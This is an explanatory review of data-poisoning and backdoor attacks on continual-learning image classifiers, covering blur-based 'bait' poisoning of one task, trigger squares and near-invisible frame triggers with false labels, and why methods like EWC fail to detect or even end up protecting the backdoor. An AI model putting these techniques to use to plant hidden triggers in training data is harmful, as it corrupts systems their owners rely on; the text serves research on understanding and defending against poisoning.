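# Data poisoning in continual learning: how small amounts of false training data corrupt a model that learns in sequence

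## How a model learns in sequence and where false data can enter

Continual learning, also called incremental or lifelong learning, means training one machine learning model on a sequence of datasets that arrive over time, usually without keeping the earlier ones. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model fails in a way the attacker wants. When a model keeps updating on data that its owner did not produce, every update gives an outsider another chance to insert false examples. By the time somebody notices, the clean data needed to repair the model may be gone. Most experiments on the problem use image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories.

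Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that companies tend to retrain a network from scratch on all their data, old and new, because continuing to train it on only the new data does not work. A method that made this work would save a great deal of computation, which is the main reason to train in sequence. It would also suit devices that have to adapt on the spot, and hospitals or other owners of private records who cannot keep old data.

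### Learning from a stream

A task is one dataset in the sequence, and the stream is the whole sequence. The model learns each task in one training step, which may take many passes over the data. Each step starts from the parameters learned on the previous task, and only the current task's data are available.

Studies in this field often use two toy streams built from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. Split MNIST divides the collection into five tasks of two digits each, such as 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. Permuted MNIST keeps all ten digits in every task but shuffles the pixels, with a different fixed shuffle for each task. The shuffled images look like static to a person, but each task is about as hard as the original for a simple fully connected network.

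If a network learns such a stream with ordinary training, it quickly loses the early tasks. Each training step changes the parameters to lower the error on the current task, without taking the error on earlier tasks into account. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that the loss was far worse than in people. McCloskey and Cohen described it as catastrophic, and it became known as catastrophic forgetting. Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the damage would be mild because the effects of many small updates on old tasks would mostly cancel out. The same network can learn both tasks if the training mixes them, so the cause is not a lack of capacity.

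In *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019), a network that learned split MNIST one pair of digits at a time, and then had to identify any of the ten digits, got 19.90% right, compared with 97.94% for a network trained on all the digits together.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) tested a simple way to reduce forgetting, a penalty that pulled every parameter equally hard towards its old value. The network kept much more of its accuracy on the first task but could no longer learn the second one properly. Stability is the ability to keep old knowledge and plasticity is the ability to take in new knowledge, and more of one tends to mean less of the other. Average accuracy can hide which one is missing, because a model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as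 a model with the reverse. So researchers also report backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks after the model has learned later ones, where a negative value means forgetting.

### Three scenarios

The difficulty of a stream depends heavily on what the model receives at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sets out the standard division. In task-incremental learning, the model is told which task each input belongs to, so it only has to choose among that task's answers. In domain-incremental learning, the model isn't told the task, but it doesn't need to work it out because every task has the same set of possible answers. In class-incremental learning, each task brings new classes, and the model has to choose among all the classes seen so far.

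Either toy stream can be used for any of the scenarios. The table lists the question the model must answer in each scenario and the accuracy that van de Ven and Tolias measured for elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a widely used method for reducing forgetting whose formula is given below.

| Scenario | Split MNIST | EWC | Permuted MNIST | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The pair is 0 and 1: which of the two is it? | 98.64% | The shuffle is known: which digit is it? | 94.74% |
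| Domain-incremental | The pair is unknown: is the digit even or odd? | 63.95% | The shuffle is unknown: which digit is it? | 94.31% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is it? | 20.01% | Which digit is it, and under which shuffle? | 25.04% |

Class-incremental learning is the hardest by a wide margin. A network that recognises only the last pair of digits scores 20% on split MNIST. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest this is because a penalty can preserve how a network separates 0 from 1 while it learns to separate 2 from 3, but the network never compares a 1 with a 2 during training. Methods that replay examples of old classes do make that comparison, and one of them, deep generative replay, reached 90.79% in the 2019 experiments.

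The scenario also matters when reading the attack papers. *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) calls class-incremental learning the most challenging and most realistic scenario. However, most earlier attacks were run in the task-incremental scenario, according to a comparison in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025). Some combinations of method and scenario are hardly worth attacking, such as EWC on class-incremental split MNIST, which retains almost no old knowledge for an attacker to damage.

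### Three families of methods

Researchers often sort methods for reducing forgetting into regularization-based methods, replay and expanding networks. Van de Ven and colleagues divide them more finely, into six strategies, in their 2024 chapter, and many methods combine several strategies.

A regularization-based method penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. EWC, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues developed at the AI company DeepMind, is the standard example, and a large share of continual learning studies still use it as a baseline. While the network learns a new task, EWC minimizes

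$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the new task. In the second, $\theta_i$ is the current value of parameter $i$, $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value at the end of the previous task, $F_i$ is its estimated importance for the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old task relative to the new one. (The original paper has $\lambda/2$, which only changes the scale.) The second term acts like a spring that pulls each parameter toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for parameters that matter more to the old task. This approach can work because many different settings of a large network perform equally well, so a good solution for the new task probably lies near the old one.

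Each parameter's importance is an average of squared gradients. After training on the old task, EWC goes back through that task's examples and computes how fast the log-probability of a label changes as the parameter moves. Squaring this rate stops increases and decreases from cancelling. The average of the squares over the examples is $F_i$, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. A high $F_i$ means that the network's answers depend heavily on that parameter. With more than two tasks, the original method adds a separate penalty for each old task, while a later version, online EWC, keeps a single penalty with a running sum of the importances.

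Implementations differ in which labels they use. The exact version uses every possible label, weighted by the probability the network assigns to it. A more common version, which needs less computation, uses only the label recorded in the dataset. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared the two on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, split into five tasks. Accuracy was 84.91% with the exact version, 83.28% with the recorded-label version and 69.53% with no penalty.

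Neither version filters out poisoned data. If the old task contained images with false labels, the recorded-label version computes gradients directly on those labels. The exact version uses the network's own predictions, which by then also reflect the false labels.

A close relative of EWC, learning without forgetting, leaves the parameters free and penalizes changes in the network's outputs instead.

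Replay mixes examples of old tasks into the training on a new one. The examples may be originals kept in a small memory, or imitations from a second model trained to generate similar data. Storing originals can raise privacy problems, and strictly speaking it breaks the rule that the old data are gone. Methods that store no originals, such as EWC, are called exemplar-free. Generated examples avoid the storage, but their quality depends on the generator. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories of photographs, van de Ven and colleagues found that deep generative replay scored 9.67% in the class-incremental scenario, barely above plain training at 7.71%. Replaying 100 stored images per class gave 37.57%.

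Expanding networks give each task new parameters and freeze the old ones. *Continual deep reinforcement learning with task-agnostic policy distillation* describes an early design, the progressive network, in which each new task gets its own column, a separate network with side connections that let it use features from the existing columns. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that adds one small expert module per task to a large frozen network and picks an expert for each input at test time. Later training cannot overwrite a frozen expert, but the model grows as tasks are added and may send an input to the wrong expert.

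### Where an attacker gets in

An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged and gives it a deceptive input at test time, such as a photograph with small pixel changes that cause a wrong answer. A poisoning attack happens earlier and changes the training data, so the model itself is faulty. Because a continual learner trains again with every task, poisoning is the natural way to attack it, as Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) point out in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*.

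Their attack, like many later ones, plants a backdoor. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to a small fraction of the training images and gives those images a false label. The model learns the real classes from the clean images, but it also learns to associate the trigger with the false label. It then works normally on ordinary inputs, so ordinary testing misses the fault, but it errs when the trigger is present. The attacker still has to get the trigger in front of the model at test time. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output.

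Clean-label poisoning alters the inputs but keeps their correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal it. For example, Pawlak and colleagues apply a standard corruption such as blur to half of the classes in a task. A model can then learn to tell classes apart by the blur and ignore what the pictures show.

The poison rate, the share of training data that the attacker has poisoned, is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to one task or the whole stream. If the stream has five equal tasks, poisoning 1% of one task poisons 0.2% of the stream. A small share of the stream can also be a large share of one task. This is more worrying, because a supplier who could never poison much of a large fixed dataset may be able to poison all of one small task.

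A threat model specifies what the attacker can see, change and know, and what the attacker wants. Published threat models differ widely. Pawlak and colleagues consider an owner who gathers data from several providers, one of whom is malicious and can alter a single task but cannot see the model or anyone else's data. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, assume a much stronger attacker who knows the dataset and the model's current state. They describe the attacker by the number of poisoned tasks, the size of each alteration, and whether the alterations shift the data systematically or only add noise around the true values. Success rates from different threat models are not directly comparable, because an attack is more alarming if it needs little access, and a defence is more reassuring if it holds against an attacker with extensive access.

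The attacker usually has one of three aims: errors on command, forced forgetting or general decline. Backdoors produce errors on command. Forced forgetting lowers accuracy on earlier tasks when the inputs contain no trigger. General decline lowers performance overall, which can include performance on future tasks. Researchers do not always use these terms in the same way. Umer and colleagues describe their backdoor as targeted forgetting, but the network still classified unmarked images from the earlier task correctly, so by the definitions here it caused errors on command. Hu and Duan group forced forgetting and general decline together as availability attacks.

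In psychology, the misinformation effect occurs when misleading details that a person hears after an event distort their memory of it. Umer and colleagues saw a parallel in a network that learns a task properly and is then trained on false examples during later tasks, which change how it responds to the first one. They therefore call the poison "misinformation" and the result a "false memory". They claim only a parallel, and Umer and Polikar state explicitly that they attribute no psychological or biological properties to neural networks. In this literature, misinformation means any deliberately false training signal, whether or not it is in words, such as a wrong label tied to a mark on an image.

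### Methods that assume honest data

Most continual learning methods are adversary-agnostic, meaning that their designers built and tested them on the assumption that nobody tampers with the data. A method built to retain whatever the model learned cannot distinguish true lessons from false ones. EWC protects a parameter because the network's answers depend on it, so a parameter that links a trigger to a false label can receive the same protection as one that helps to recognise the digit 7. Lin and colleagues extend the argument to the other two families of methods. A contaminated replay memory may expose the model to the poisoned examples repeatedly, and freezing an expert that has learned a backdoor shields the backdoor from later correction. Rejecting every abrupt change in the data would not help much, since a new task is also an abrupt change. Hu and Duan find that, in their theoretical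 setting, frequent poisoned shifts can be statistically indistinguishable from legitimate ones.

The points above are inferred from how the methods work, and one counterpoint is that models also forget what they learned from false data. Lin and colleagues note that traditional backdoors are subject to this forgetting as training goes on. Attackers have responded with backdoors designed to persist, for example by targeting the neurons that stay most stable from task to task.

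## Why one poisoned step harms a sequence more than it harms a fixed dataset

Suppose a supplier provides ten of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100 and blurs every picture in five of them. The blurred pictures are 5% of the data. If the owner trains on all the classes at once, a random batch of 100 pictures contains about five blurred ones, and the rest keep training the network on the other classes. If the supplier's ten classes instead form one task in a stream, blurred pictures make up about half of every batch throughout that training step, and no pictures from the other 90 classes appear.

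The absence of old pictures matters as much as the higher concentration. In a mixed batch, an update that spoils the recognition of cats raises the loss on the cat pictures, and later updates repair it. An exemplar-free learner has no cat pictures left, so it depends on some substitute for the old data. The substitute can be contaminated too, as in learning without forgetting (LwF), the method that penalizes changes in a network's outputs. In the procedure of Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, the owner first runs the new task's images through the old network and records the probabilities it gives to the old classes. Training then minimizes, apart from a small weight-decay term,

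$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(y_n, \hat{y}_n) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(y_o, \hat{y}_o)$$

Here $y_n$ are the labels of the new images, $y_o$ are the recorded probabilities, and $\hat{y}_n$ and $\hat{y}_o$ are the network's current outputs for the new and old classes. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training holds the network to the recorded probabilities, which serve as its memory of the old task. Both terms use the new images. If those are blurred, the recorded probabilities are the old network's outputs for blurred pictures of unfamiliar objects, which are a poor guide to how it should treat sharp pictures of familiar ones. Li and Hoiem warned that even unpoisoned new images may sample the old task poorly.

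A sequence also lets some attackers choose when to add poison. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) treats both the amount of poison and the training stage at which it enters as under the attacker's control. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) adds that an attacker who can observe the learner can see the effect of the last alteration and adapt the next one. However, a data supplier may be able to do neither. The supplier that Pawlak and colleagues consider doesn't even know when the owner will use the data, so their experiments are a good test of how much harm comes from the sequence itself.

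### One blurred task

Pawlak and colleagues (Proceedings of the Fourth Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents, 2026) used ordinary image corruptions such as blur, noise and reduced contrast. Researchers normally apply these to test images to measure how well a trained classifier works on degraded images. Here the attacker applies them to the training images of one task and leaves the labels correct. The attacker cannot see the model, and so cannot tune the corruptions to it.

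The simplest version corrupts every class in the task. The "bait" version corrupts half the classes and leaves the others sharp, so the model can tell, say, deer from dogs by blur alone.

For the main comparison, the researchers split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and blurred the images in the third. They tested the models on clean images in the class-incremental scenario and averaged the results over five runs. Joint training means training on all ten classes together, with the same images blurred. The table gives the final accuracy in percent.

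| Training | Blurred classes | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | None | 93.6 | 93.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Joint | Both | 0.1 | 94.1 | 93.1 | 74.9 |
| Joint | One (bait) | 46.2 | 93.8 | 92.7 | 83.8 |
| LwF | None | 50.2 | 62.3 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| LwF | Both | 39.9 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| LwF | One (bait) | 41.9 | 43.8 | 50.2 | 46.0 |

Under the bait attack, joint training's accuracy on the eight other classes changed by less than one point. LwF lost 18.5 points on earlier tasks and 13.7 on later ones, although the attacker had not altered the data for either.

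The last column shows, however, that joint training lost more accuracy overall when both classes were blurred, dropping 18.2 points against 2.7 for LwF. This is probably because blur occurs only in the poisoned pair in the joint dataset, so it works as a perfect label for that pair. A sharp test picture from either class then looks like it belongs to another class, which would explain an accuracy of 0.1%. In the sequence, the model trains on the two blurred classes by themselves, and blur doesn't help to tell them apart. So a sequential learner doesn't always lose more total accuracy from a poisoned task, but the damage does reach classes whose data were clean.

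The bait attack spreads so widely because the network learns during the poisoned task that sharpness points to a single class, and almost all test images are sharp. In the joint dataset, a sharp image could show any of nine classes, so the network still has to use the object to classify it. Pawlak and colleagues found that one of their attacked models almost never chose the class with blurred training images and chose the sharp class paired with it far too often, at the expense of other classes. They also found that the model's internal arrangement of clean test images had shifted slightly, without a general collapse, and that the shift carried over into the class boundaries learned in later tasks.

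An experiment without any attacker supports this explanation. In *Where is the Truth?*, Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024) trained networks to decide whether a computer-generated scene contained both a sphere and a small cube. Each of the three tasks had its own shortcut. In the first, every "yes" picture also contained a blue object and no "no" picture did. The shortcut was a metal object in the second task and a large object in the third. The shortcuts contradicted one another across tasks, so training on all three together favored the real rule, and a network trained this way scored 95.7% on pictures without a shortcut. A network that learned the tasks in order, keeping all earlier data, scored 72.6%. Guessing would score 50%, and EWC scored 50.0%, while standard replay with 100 stored images scored 51.0%.

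The 72.6% is surprising because that network ended up training on the same data as the joint one. It suggests that a network that has learned a shortcut may keep using it even after training on contrary evidence. But joint training has an advantage only when the data includes such evidence. In a second version of the dataset, Busch and colleagues let each shortcut appear only in its own task, and joint training also fell to 50%. *Continual Feature Selection* (2022) uses the term "local spurious features" for clues that work only because the rest of the data is missing, and suggests that they cause a good part of the accuracy loss usually blamed on forgetting.

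Pawlak and colleagues found that the attack also worked on larger streams, though the bait version was not always stronger. They divided CIFAR-100 into a first task of 50 classes and five tasks of ten, and poisoned the fourth task. LwF's overall accuracy fell from 48.8% to 39.1% when they blurred all ten classes, and to 39.9% when they blurred only five as bait. The bait did more damage to later tasks, 7.4 points compared with 1.1 for blurring all ten. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and somewhat larger pictures, blurring the whole task did more damage on every measure, lowering overall accuracy from 41.3% to 29.7%, compared with 35.1% for the bait. A mixture of five corruptions generally harmed the other tasks less than a single corruption did.

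### Stability moves the damage, and the first task matters most

When Pawlak and colleagues made the model more stable by raising $\lambda$ in LwF from 1 to 10, the loss on future tasks shrank from 12.6 points to 7.4, but the loss on past tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1. The loss on future tasks shrank because a model that takes in less of the new data also takes in less of the poison. The loss on past tasks may have grown for two reasons. A higher $\lambda$ improves accuracy on past tasks when the data are clean, so there is more to lose. It also gives more weight to recorded answers that came from corrupted images.

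Poisoning the first task did by far the most harm to the rest of the stream. A model that started on bait-poisoned data struggled to learn useful features later, even though every later task was clean. Pawlak and colleagues play this down because an owner has more control over the first task, or the model's starting point, than over later data. That is reasonable if the owner can start from their own data.

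Older work on ordinary training suggests why early corruption might last. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks on blurred CIFAR-10 pictures before giving them 160 passes over the sharp originals. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was up to three times the normal level. Forty passes of blur late in training had little or no effect. Blurring the pictures also did more harm than replacing them with pure noise. A network learns nothing from noise, but it learns from blurred pictures that pictures have no fine detail. Scrambling the labels or turning the pictures upside down did no lasting harm. These networks saw the same ten classes throughout, so the parallel with a stream of new classes is only suggestive.

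Federated learning, in which many participants repeatedly train a shared model on their own data, shows the opposite pattern. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that early poison fades once the attackers leave, which makes attacks late in training more effective. A plausible reason for the difference is that honest participants keep supplying clean examples of the affected class, whereas a class normally appears only once in a class-incremental stream.

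### A validation set from the same batch

Testing the model after each update can miss the poisoning, because the owner usually sets aside part of the new task's data as the validation set. If the supplier has blurred the images in half of the classes, the validation images of those classes are blurred too, and a network that relies on blur will pass the test.

Pawlak and colleagues tested attacks on LwF with CIFAR-100, and accuracy on the validation images looked reasonable in all of them. On clean test images, which a real owner would not have, accuracy on the task just learned was 78.9% without poison, 64.4% when the whole task was blurred, 52.2% with the bait, and 37.1% with five different corruptions spread over the whole task. The owner also doesn't know what score to expect, because a new task may be hard. The validation set covers only the new classes, so the owner cannot use it to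 detect damage to the old ones.

Many defences developed for fixed datasets assume that the defender has a clean validation set. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of data poisoning, lists a separate set of this kind among the things a defender may have, but *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) points out that picking one out of poisoned data is difficult. According to *SAGE* (2026), earlier tests of five defences that compare new data with a trusted set found that they collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. A validation set taken at random from a bait-poisoned task would be about 50% poisoned.

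Filters that look for unusual examples have a similar problem, because a blurred picture isn't unusual in a task full of blurred pictures. Pawlak and colleagues therefore proposed checking how the model itself changes during a task and undoing suspicious updates.

### How much poison the attack needs

The attack requires corrupting only a small share of the whole stream, but a large share of one task's data. On CIFAR-100, corrupting every image in half of the task's classes meant altering 5% of all the training data. Corrupting only 80% of the images in those classes, or 4% of all the data, made the attack much weaker. The network can learn from the remaining clean images what the class looks like without the corruption, so the shortcut stops being reliable. The share of images corrupted mattered more than how severely each one was corrupted. Once at least 90% of the images in the affected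 classes were corrupted, even milder corruption caused damage, although the mildest level scarcely affected the other tasks. The attacker therefore has to control nearly all the examples of some classes, which is plausible for the sole supplier of those classes but not for someone who slips a few pictures into a public collection.

Storing examples from earlier tasks also weakens the attack. With a memory of 2,000 images and otherwise plain training, the bait attack on CIFAR-10 changed accuracy by 0.1 points on earlier tasks and 0.5 points on later ones. Accuracy on the poisoned task still fell, as it did in joint training. Pawlak and colleagues consider this protection somewhat artificial, because they poisoned only one task, so the memory was always clean when the attack began. Hu and Duan found that iCaRL, which keeps representative images of each old class, had a similar advantage over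 EWC when an attacker poisoned 10 of 100 tasks. The advantage disappeared in a separate test with frequent, carefully placed noise.

The memory that protected against blur in Pawlak and colleagues' experiments does not protect against every single-step attack. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) trained iCaRL on MNIST one digit at a time and replaced all the images of one digit with images of a digit due later in the stream. The model might, for example, learn pictures of a 9 under the label 0. When the real 9s arrived, it had to learn a second label for pictures it already knew. Accuracy on the later digit fell by up to 60 points, and the largest drop again came from poisoning the first step. However, the attacker needs examples of a class the model has not yet been taught, and anyone who looked at the pictures would notice the swap.

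Their EWC results are much weaker evidence about vulnerability because, as on split MNIST, EWC had little old knowledge left to damage. Without poison, EWC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 18.2% overall and 11.6% on the earlier tasks, close to the 10% that guessing among ten classes would give. The bait lowered overall accuracy to 14.8%, and blurring both classes raised it to 18.6%.

Two recent analyses explain the weak baseline. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) traces part of the weakness to EWC's importance scores. For the final layer, each score depends on the square of the gap between the predicted probability and the correct answer. If a trained network gives the right class a probability of 0.99, the squared gap is 0.0001, so EWC hardly protects the parameters behind the network's most confident answers. The paper's fix reverses the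 signs of the network's raw outputs while computing the scores, which keeps the gap large.

*Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun et al., 2026) argues that better importance scores cannot fully prevent forgetting in elastic weight consolidation (EWC). In class-incremental learning, old and new classes share one output layer, and training on each new picture lowers the outputs for old classes in a way that depends on that picture. EWC's penalty depends only on the current parameters, so its correction is the same for every picture and can at best cancel the average effect. A test of poisoning against parameter penalties would be more informative in the task-incremental scenario, where EWC forgets far less.

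## Hidden marks that make a model misjudge an earlier task

Blurring half of a task's images lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, so an owner who had kept some clean test images would notice. A backdoor leaves that accuracy almost unchanged. When a model learns tasks in sequence, an attacker can also wait until it has finished learning one task, put the trigger into the training data of another, and later use the trigger to cause errors on the first. Umer and colleagues tested this attack, which isn't possible with a fixed dataset, in 2020.

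### Where the poison enters the loss

The model first learns Task 1 from clean data. When a later task arrives, the attacker adds a small square to 1% of that task's training images and gives those images a false label. This is about 600 images on permuted MNIST, where every task has 60,000 training images, and about 120 on split MNIST. The model then trains with EWC as usual. Afterwards, the attacker puts the same square on test images from Task 1, although no Task 1 training image contained it.

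During a poisoned task $t$, EWC minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta;\, D_t \cup B_t) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $D_t$ is the genuine data for the task and $B_t$ is the set of marked images with false labels. The poison appears only in the first term. The network can lower that term by learning the genuine digits and also learning to associate the square with the false label. This association is easy to learn because the square looks the same every time, while handwriting varies.

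The penalty in the second term is supposed to protect Task 1, and at this point its importance scores $F_i$ come from clean data. It still does little to keep the square out, for a reason that follows from how EWC computes the scores. Take a weight $w_{jk}$ that connects pixel $k$ to unit $j$ in the first hidden layer. For any one image,

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial w_{jk}} = x_k\,\delta_j$$

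where $p$ is the probability of the label, $x_k$ is the brightness of the pixel, with 0 for black, and $\delta_j$ measures how strongly the unit's input affects $\log p$. Suppose the square covers pixels that are black in every Task 1 image, as the corners of MNIST pictures are. Then $x_k$ is 0 throughout Task 1, every one of these derivatives is 0, and so is the importance of the weight. Later training can change the weight as much as it likes without any penalty. The change also has no effect on unmarked Task 1 images, because the weight multiplies a zero. It takes effect only when somebody lights up the pixel.

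So EWC is doing what its designers intended. It protects what Task 1 needed, and Task 1 never needed the corners.

Things change once the poisoned task is over. EWC now computes importance scores for that task too, and in the implementation by van de Ven and Tolias, which Umer and colleagues used, it computes them on the task's own training data. The marked images are part of those data. The new score for each parameter is therefore roughly

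$$F_i \approx 0.99\,F_i^{\text{clean}} + 0.01\,F_i^{\text{marked}}$$

It may seem that the false association gets only 1% of the protection. But for weights attached to pixels that are black in all the clean images, the clean part is zero, so whatever importance they have comes entirely from the marked images. Other weights can get more than 1% as well, because EWC gives so little importance to the parameters behind confident answers. If the network gives its answer a probability of 0.99 on clean images and 0.9 on marked ones, marked images count a hundred times as much each, and 1% of the images contributes about as much as the other 99%. (These probabilities are only an illustration. If the network became equally confident about both kinds, the advantage would disappear.)

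From then on, EWC penalizes later training that would weaken the link between the square and the false label. It is hard to say in general how large the penalty is. Van de Ven and Tolias found that the scores become very small after easy tasks, such as telling two digits apart, and they had to compensate with values of $\lambda$ several orders of magnitude larger than usual. With an ordinary $\lambda$, EWC might protect neither the digit task nor the backdoor very well.

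Later attackers have tried to exploit the importance scores deliberately. *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (2026) describes an attack on synaptic intelligence, a relative of EWC that tracks each parameter's importance during training. The attacker trains a generator to design a trigger that makes marked images produce the same importance values as clean images of the class the attacker wants the model to choose. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) also describes backdoors designed to keep working through later tasks. The square used in 2020 was much cruder, and any protection it received was a side effect.

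### Separating marked images from clean ones

Umer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on streams of five tasks. The sustained attack kept adding poison as the model learned the later tasks. The short-term attack added it during only part of the sequence, and the single-task attack added it to only one task. Every poisoned task had the same small share of marked images.

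They then measured accuracy on Task 1 with different proportions of marked test images, including none and 50%. This fits the way they describe the attack, as a means of controlling how much the model "forgets": the more test images the attacker marks, the lower the accuracy. But it makes the numbers hard to interpret, because a half-marked test set mixes two quite different results. If a share $q$ of the test images carries the mark, then

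$$A_q = (1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{marked}}$$

With $q = 0.5$, this gives

$$A_{\text{marked}} = 2A_{0.5} - A_{\text{clean}}$$

After the single-task attack on split MNIST, accuracy was 96.4% on clean images and 75.2% on the half-marked set. Accuracy on the marked images alone must have been about $2 \times 75.2 - 96.4 = 54\%$. This calculation doubles any random error in the half-marked accuracy, so small differences between the results mean little.

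The table gives the accuracy on marked Task 1 images recovered this way. In the last row, the model gives every marked image the false label, so it is correct only on images that actually belong to that class.

| Attack | Permuted MNIST | Split MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained | about 39% | about 54% |
| Short-term | about 83% | about 54% |
| Single task | about 85% | about 54% |
| Complete success | about 10% | about 50% |

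On split MNIST, all three attacks came close to complete success. On permuted MNIST, however, the network still classified about 85% of the marked images correctly after the single-task attack. If clean accuracy on permuted MNIST was about 95%, close to the average that van de Ven and Tolias measured for EWC, the single-task attack caused about 12% of the largest possible drop in accuracy and the sustained attack about 66%. On split MNIST, the single-task attack caused 91% of the largest possible drop.

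Umer and colleagues conclude that an attacker can compromise a network's memory by poisoning as little as 1% of the data for a single task. Their split MNIST results support this well. On permuted MNIST, poisoning one task had a measurable effect, but the trigger did not work reliably.

The calculation also explains an odd result on split MNIST. Accuracy on marked images was about the same under all three attacks, but the single-task attack appeared more severe than the longer ones on the half-marked test set because the model happened to do slightly worse on the clean half.

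Permuted MNIST was much harder to attack, and one likely reason is that the shuffle moves pen strokes onto pixels that are always black in ordinary pictures. Later tasks then need the weights attached to those pixels to recognise digits, and training on those tasks interferes with what the network learned from the square. Another likely reason is that the tasks look nothing alike, so a network may process a marked picture from Task 1 quite differently from one in a later shuffle. The short-term attack did hardly better than the single-task attack, while the sustained attack did far better. This would fit a backdoor that fades when the poisoning stops, but testing this would need longer experiments.

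Each Split MNIST task has only two possible answers, so a network would score 50% on marked images if it guessed at random or gave them all the same answer, whether or not that was the answer the attacker wanted. An accuracy of 54% shows that the square destroys the network's ability to tell 0 from 1, but not that the attacker controls the result. Establishing that also requires the attack success rate.

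Accuracy on clean Task 1 images barely changed, so the damage isn't forgetting in the usual sense, and backward transfer computed on those images would look normal. On the half-marked test set, backward transfer would be strongly negative, but how negative would depend on how many test images the attacker chose to mark.

### Marks too faint to see

A human inspector who looked at enough of the poisoned images would notice a square that kept appearing with wrong labels. In *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, Umer and Polikar (2021) replaced the square with a frame around the digit. They raised the brightness of the frame's pixels from 0 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 is white, which is too small a change for people to see. An inspector could still notice wrong labels, such as a 7 labeled 0, but would see no pattern in the images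 connecting them.

A network can learn from a mark this faint, probably because the frame covers a large area. In their 2022 follow-up paper, Umer and Polikar give its width as 5 pixels, which makes 460 pixels in a 28-by-28 image. Each adds 0.03, for a total of 13.8, about as much as 14 fully white pixels. A hidden unit sums its inputs, so it can respond strongly to the frame if its weights for those pixels all shift slightly in the same direction.

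They tested the frame on rotation MNIST. The first task used unrotated digits, and each of the other four rotated them by its own fixed angle of up to 60 degrees. The test was domain-incremental, meaning that every task had the same ten possible answers. The attacker always used 0 as the false label. In the 2021 experiments, 1% of the data in each of Tasks 2 to 5 carried the frame. In the 2022 experiments, the attacker poisoned only Task 5, long after the model had learned Task 1.

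For the test after the attack, Umer and Polikar put the frame on every Task 1 image except the zeros. A completely successful attack would therefore leave accuracy at about 10%, because the model would classify only the zeros correctly. The table shows Task 1 accuracy for EWC, online EWC and synaptic intelligence. Results for the attacked cases are averages over ten runs.

| Method | No attack | Tasks 2 to 5 poisoned | Only Task 5 poisoned |
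|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 88.2% | 9.7% | 10% |
| Online EWC | 87.1% | 9.7% | 11% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 88.3% | 11.1% | 14% |

These numbers are more convincing than those from split MNIST, because guessing can't explain them. If the frame had merely confused the network, it would have got about a tenth of the marked images right by luck, and accuracy on the whole test would have been about 19%. Instead, EWC got almost none of the marked images right. Accuracy on the other tasks, which the researchers tested without the frame, barely changed. On Task 2, for example, EWC scored 96.4% without an attack and 96.3% after the 2021 attack.

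Poisoning one task worked almost as well as poisoning four. On permuted MNIST, poisoning one task left 85% of marked images correctly classified, so the attack was far more effective here, even with a fainter mark. Two differences between the streams probably explain some of this. A rotated 7 still looks much like an upright 7, so the network can process both with the same hidden units. The tasks also share their output labels, which the tasks in the 2020 experiments apparently did not.

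After the attack, the papers report Task 1 accuracy only with the frame on nine of the ten digits. They give no score for a fully unmarked Task 1, so we have to assume that the model still classified those digits normally, which is reasonable given how well the other tasks held up. Like the half-marked test sets, the reported average over all five tasks mixes marked and unmarked images. For EWC, it falls from 95% to 79% because one of the five scores now comes from marked images. An owner who averaged over ordinary images would presumably see no such fall.

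Umer and Polikar interpret the results as showing that a model's ability to retain knowledge can work against it. The experiments don't test this, because the backdoor never has to survive training on a clean task. When only Task 5 is poisoned, training ends there, so there is no later task during which EWC could protect what the model learned from the frame. When Tasks 2 to 5 are all poisoned, the model receives new poisoned data until training ends.

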